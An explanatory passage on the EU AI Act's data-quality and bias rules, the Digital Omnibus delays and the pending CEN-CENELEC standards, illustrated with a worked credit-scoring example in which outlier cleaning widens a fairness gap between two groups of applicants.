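In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the test of strict necessity and defining the scope clearly, according to the National Law Review.

Some of these conditions fit poorly with the technical evidence. A correction that works in one population can fail in another, so a company may need to measure the gap again after deleting the group records. The ban on access by other parties could also make it harder to bring in an outside auditor. Article 4a does not require companies outside the high-risk provider rules to look for bias.

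Davenport, who convenes the European working group on data standards, said in June 2025 that the group was not writing a standard for the original permission because it was conditional and not a requirement, there was little earlier work to build on, and nobody knew how to standardize phrases such as "strictly necessary". A company that wants to rely on Article 4a therefore has to interpret such phrases itself.

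### Postponed duties and unfinished standards

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for listed uses such as credit scoring, originally due on 2 August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, so European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The permission to use sensitive data starts earlier so that providers can prepare.

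The delay occurred mainly because the European standards were late. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. If a company follows a cited standard, authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the law the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company can comply in other ways, but it then has to justify them itself.

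Only one standard had reached this stage by early December 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July and the Commission cited it on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for an organization's quality management system, so it concerns procedures rather than the size of any gap between groups.

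The two standards closest to Article 10 are still drafts. One, prEN 18284, covers datasets, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)* describes metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The other, prEN 18283, covers bias, and its draft opened for public comment in October 2026. In July, Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, listed the main European drafts in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). One of these concerns cybersecurity and another the accuracy of computer vision, but none has robustness in its title.

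The outlines that Davenport presented in 2025 suggest that the standards may treat poisoning and bias separately, even though both can affect the same training data. The dataset standard had sections on poisoned data and on removing bias, but the section on poisoning referred readers to the cybersecurity standard and the section on bias referred them to the bias standard. A developer could follow all three documents and still not learn that a defence against poisoning can discard examples from a minority group. The drafts may have changed since then.

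CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. Under the decision described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result at the public comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the bodies address the comments in the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, its first version could go into use with known objections unanswered. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

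### A credit model that cleaning makes less fair

Suppose a European lender builds a model to predict who will repay. Its cleaning software treats unusual incomes as errors and replaces them with the median. Many people in group B do seasonal work, and their irregular incomes are genuine. The lender tests the model on 800 applicants from group A, 600 of whom would repay, and 200 from group B, 120 of whom would repay:

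| | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for everyone | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy for A / B | 80% / 77% | 85% / 73% |
| True-positive rate for A / B | 80% / 75% | 85% / 65% |
| False-positive rate for both | 20% | 15% |
| Share accepted from A / B | 65% / 53% | 67.5% / 45% |

Cleaning raises accuracy by about three points and widens the true-positive gap from 5 points to 20. Guha and colleagues found the same pattern in most cases where outlier cleaning raised accuracy. These parts of the AI Act would apply:

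| Step | Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the system | Annex III | Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk |
| Replacing unusual incomes | Article 10(2)(c) and (d) | Proper management of cleaning, and stated assumptions about what the data measure |
| Checking the cleaned table | Article 10(3) and (4) | Data that are representative, suited to the setting and as free of errors as possible |
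| Looking for bias | Article 10(2)(f) and (g) | An examination for likely biases, and appropriate measures against them |
| Using records of ethnicity | Article 4a | Strict necessity and the six conditions |
| Testing the model | Article 9(8) | Tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance |
| Reporting the results | Article 15(3) and Annex IV | Declared accuracy, including accuracy for specific groups in the technical file |
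| Combining the measures | Article 9(4) | Consideration of how the requirements interact, and an appropriate balance |

Replacing a seasonal worker's true income with the median creates an error, so the demand for error-free data is a weak defence of the lender's cleaning. Leaving genuine incomes alone would serve both the data-quality rule and the bias rule, so the two rules don't really conflict here. The lender would have to check some of the flagged incomes against payslips to find out whether they are genuine.

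The bias rule is less clear. Article 10 requires the lender to examine its datasets, but the 20-point gap appears only in the trained model's predictions. A lender that compared only the cleaned tables might find the same share of good payers in each group as before and conclude nothing was wrong. Article 9, on risk management, should cover this case because it requires providers to deal with foreseeable risks to fundamental rights from the system as a whole.

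Article 9 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring joint tests. A lender must test the finished system before using it, with data cleaning and any fairness correction in place. The article does not explicitly require the lender to compare that result with the result of each step on its own, which is how it would discover that cleaning had caused a fairness gap. Article 9(4) requires "due consideration" of interactions between the Act's requirements, but a lender could argue that a written discussion is enough. It also requires a balance between those requirements but does not rank them.

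Which model passes therefore depends on the thresholds the lender sets in advance. Only the cleaned model reaches 80% accuracy, and only the uncleaned one keeps the true-positive gap to ten points or less. A lender that requires both has to look for a better way to clean the data, because neither model passes.

Nobody outside the company has to approve the choice before the model goes into use, though authorities can inspect the model afterwards. According to the Omnibus recitals, biometric systems are the only listed use that currently requires outside assessment bodies, so the lender assesses its own credit model. A private lender that puts its model into service before December 2027 doesn't have to meet these duties until it significantly changes the design.

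The lender would be the provider even if it never sold the model. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider to include a company that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that bought the model would be a deployer, with fewer duties, and might never see how the seller had cleaned the data.

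### What practitioners do

Many people who prepare data have not yet made fairness a routine part of their work. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine learning products, in roles from labelling to management, for *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*. They began recruiting in November 2024, well before the high-risk duties were due to apply.

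The most common activity was filling in missing values, which 66% of respondents did, although Guha and colleagues found that this can worsen equal opportunity. When asked about priorities for the data processing stage, 114 people chose completeness, while only 34 chose fairness.

Missing critical values were also the most common problem, at 43%, followed by poor documentation (41%), privacy (37%), wrong values (33%) and biased data (30%). The main reason for fixing data problems, given by 68%, was their effect on model performance. Relying on performance is risky, since the lender's cleaning also improved it.

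Respondents whose teams worked on fair representation were more likely to report biased data as an unsolved problem (correlation 0.58). The researchers don't conclude from this that the work is useless. Teams probably take it up where bias is already visible, and they may also find more bias because they look for it. Work on fair representation also correlated with concern about regulatory risk (0.43), which suggests but doesn't prove that the law influences what teams do.

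Respondents most wanted tools for automated data validation (69 people) and regulatory compliance (68). Fewer wanted tools for bias detection (51). A tool that checked only for blanks and impossible values would approve the lender's cleaned table. It would also need to compare the trained model's results across groups.

The sample isn't representative. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and almost 30% of respondents worked for organizations with more than 1,000 employees, so smaller companies may well do less than respondents reported. They also asked about activities without testing how well people performed them.

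The researchers also found a tension between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The AI Act calls for complete and representative data, while the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary. A lender that collects more details about seasonal workers to better predict their repayments must be able to justify each detail.

### Flexible standards or numerical limits

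The best argument for flexible standards is that one number can't suit every population. If a law limited both the parity gap and the gaps in error rates to five points, then by Smola and Smola's formula the true- and false-positive rates of the lender's model could differ by at most 67 points, because the base rates of its two groups differ by 15 points. For the 200 job applicants, whose base rates differ by 30 points, the maximum would be 33 points, less than half of what the classifier achieved. The same limit would have little effect on the lender but make hiring models much less useful.

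A limit on the gap alone would also allow levelling down. The lender could comply by rejecting more good payers from group A until that group's true-positive rate fell to 65%. Small companies with few people in a group could also pass or fail by chance.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus bought time but made mostly cosmetic changes. Numerical limits could add to the burden of compliance, but they might also reduce it, because a company that knows the limit spends less on working out what the law means. The recitals of the Omnibus attribute higher than expected compliance costs to missing standards.

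The argument for numerical fairness requirements is that, without them, companies decide what counts as fair. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, argues that limited transparency and oversight leave companies considerable power to define fairness. The credit example supports this, since the lender chooses the measure, sets the threshold and assesses itself. Napolitano also describes two 2025 rulings in which equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by gender. Both followed an investigation by Global Witness, a campaign group. Outsiders can see who receives an advertisement more easily than they can see which loan applicants would have repaid.

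The four-fifths rule from US employment law is a crude test, but it can reveal a problem. Although it wouldn't bind a European lender, the uncleaned model would pass it because B's acceptance rate is 82% of A's, while the cleaned model would fail at 67%. The classifier for the 200 job applicants would also fail, even though it satisfied equalized odds.

A numerical limit therefore works better if providers must explain exceeding it than if they are forbidden to exceed it. If the bias standard required a provider to report each group's rates before and after every cleaning step, and to justify any step that widened a gap by more than a set amount, the lender would have to explain the jump from 5 points to 20. It could still keep a gap that came from a real difference in base rates, but it would struggle to justify one that came from overwriting seasonal workers' true incomes.
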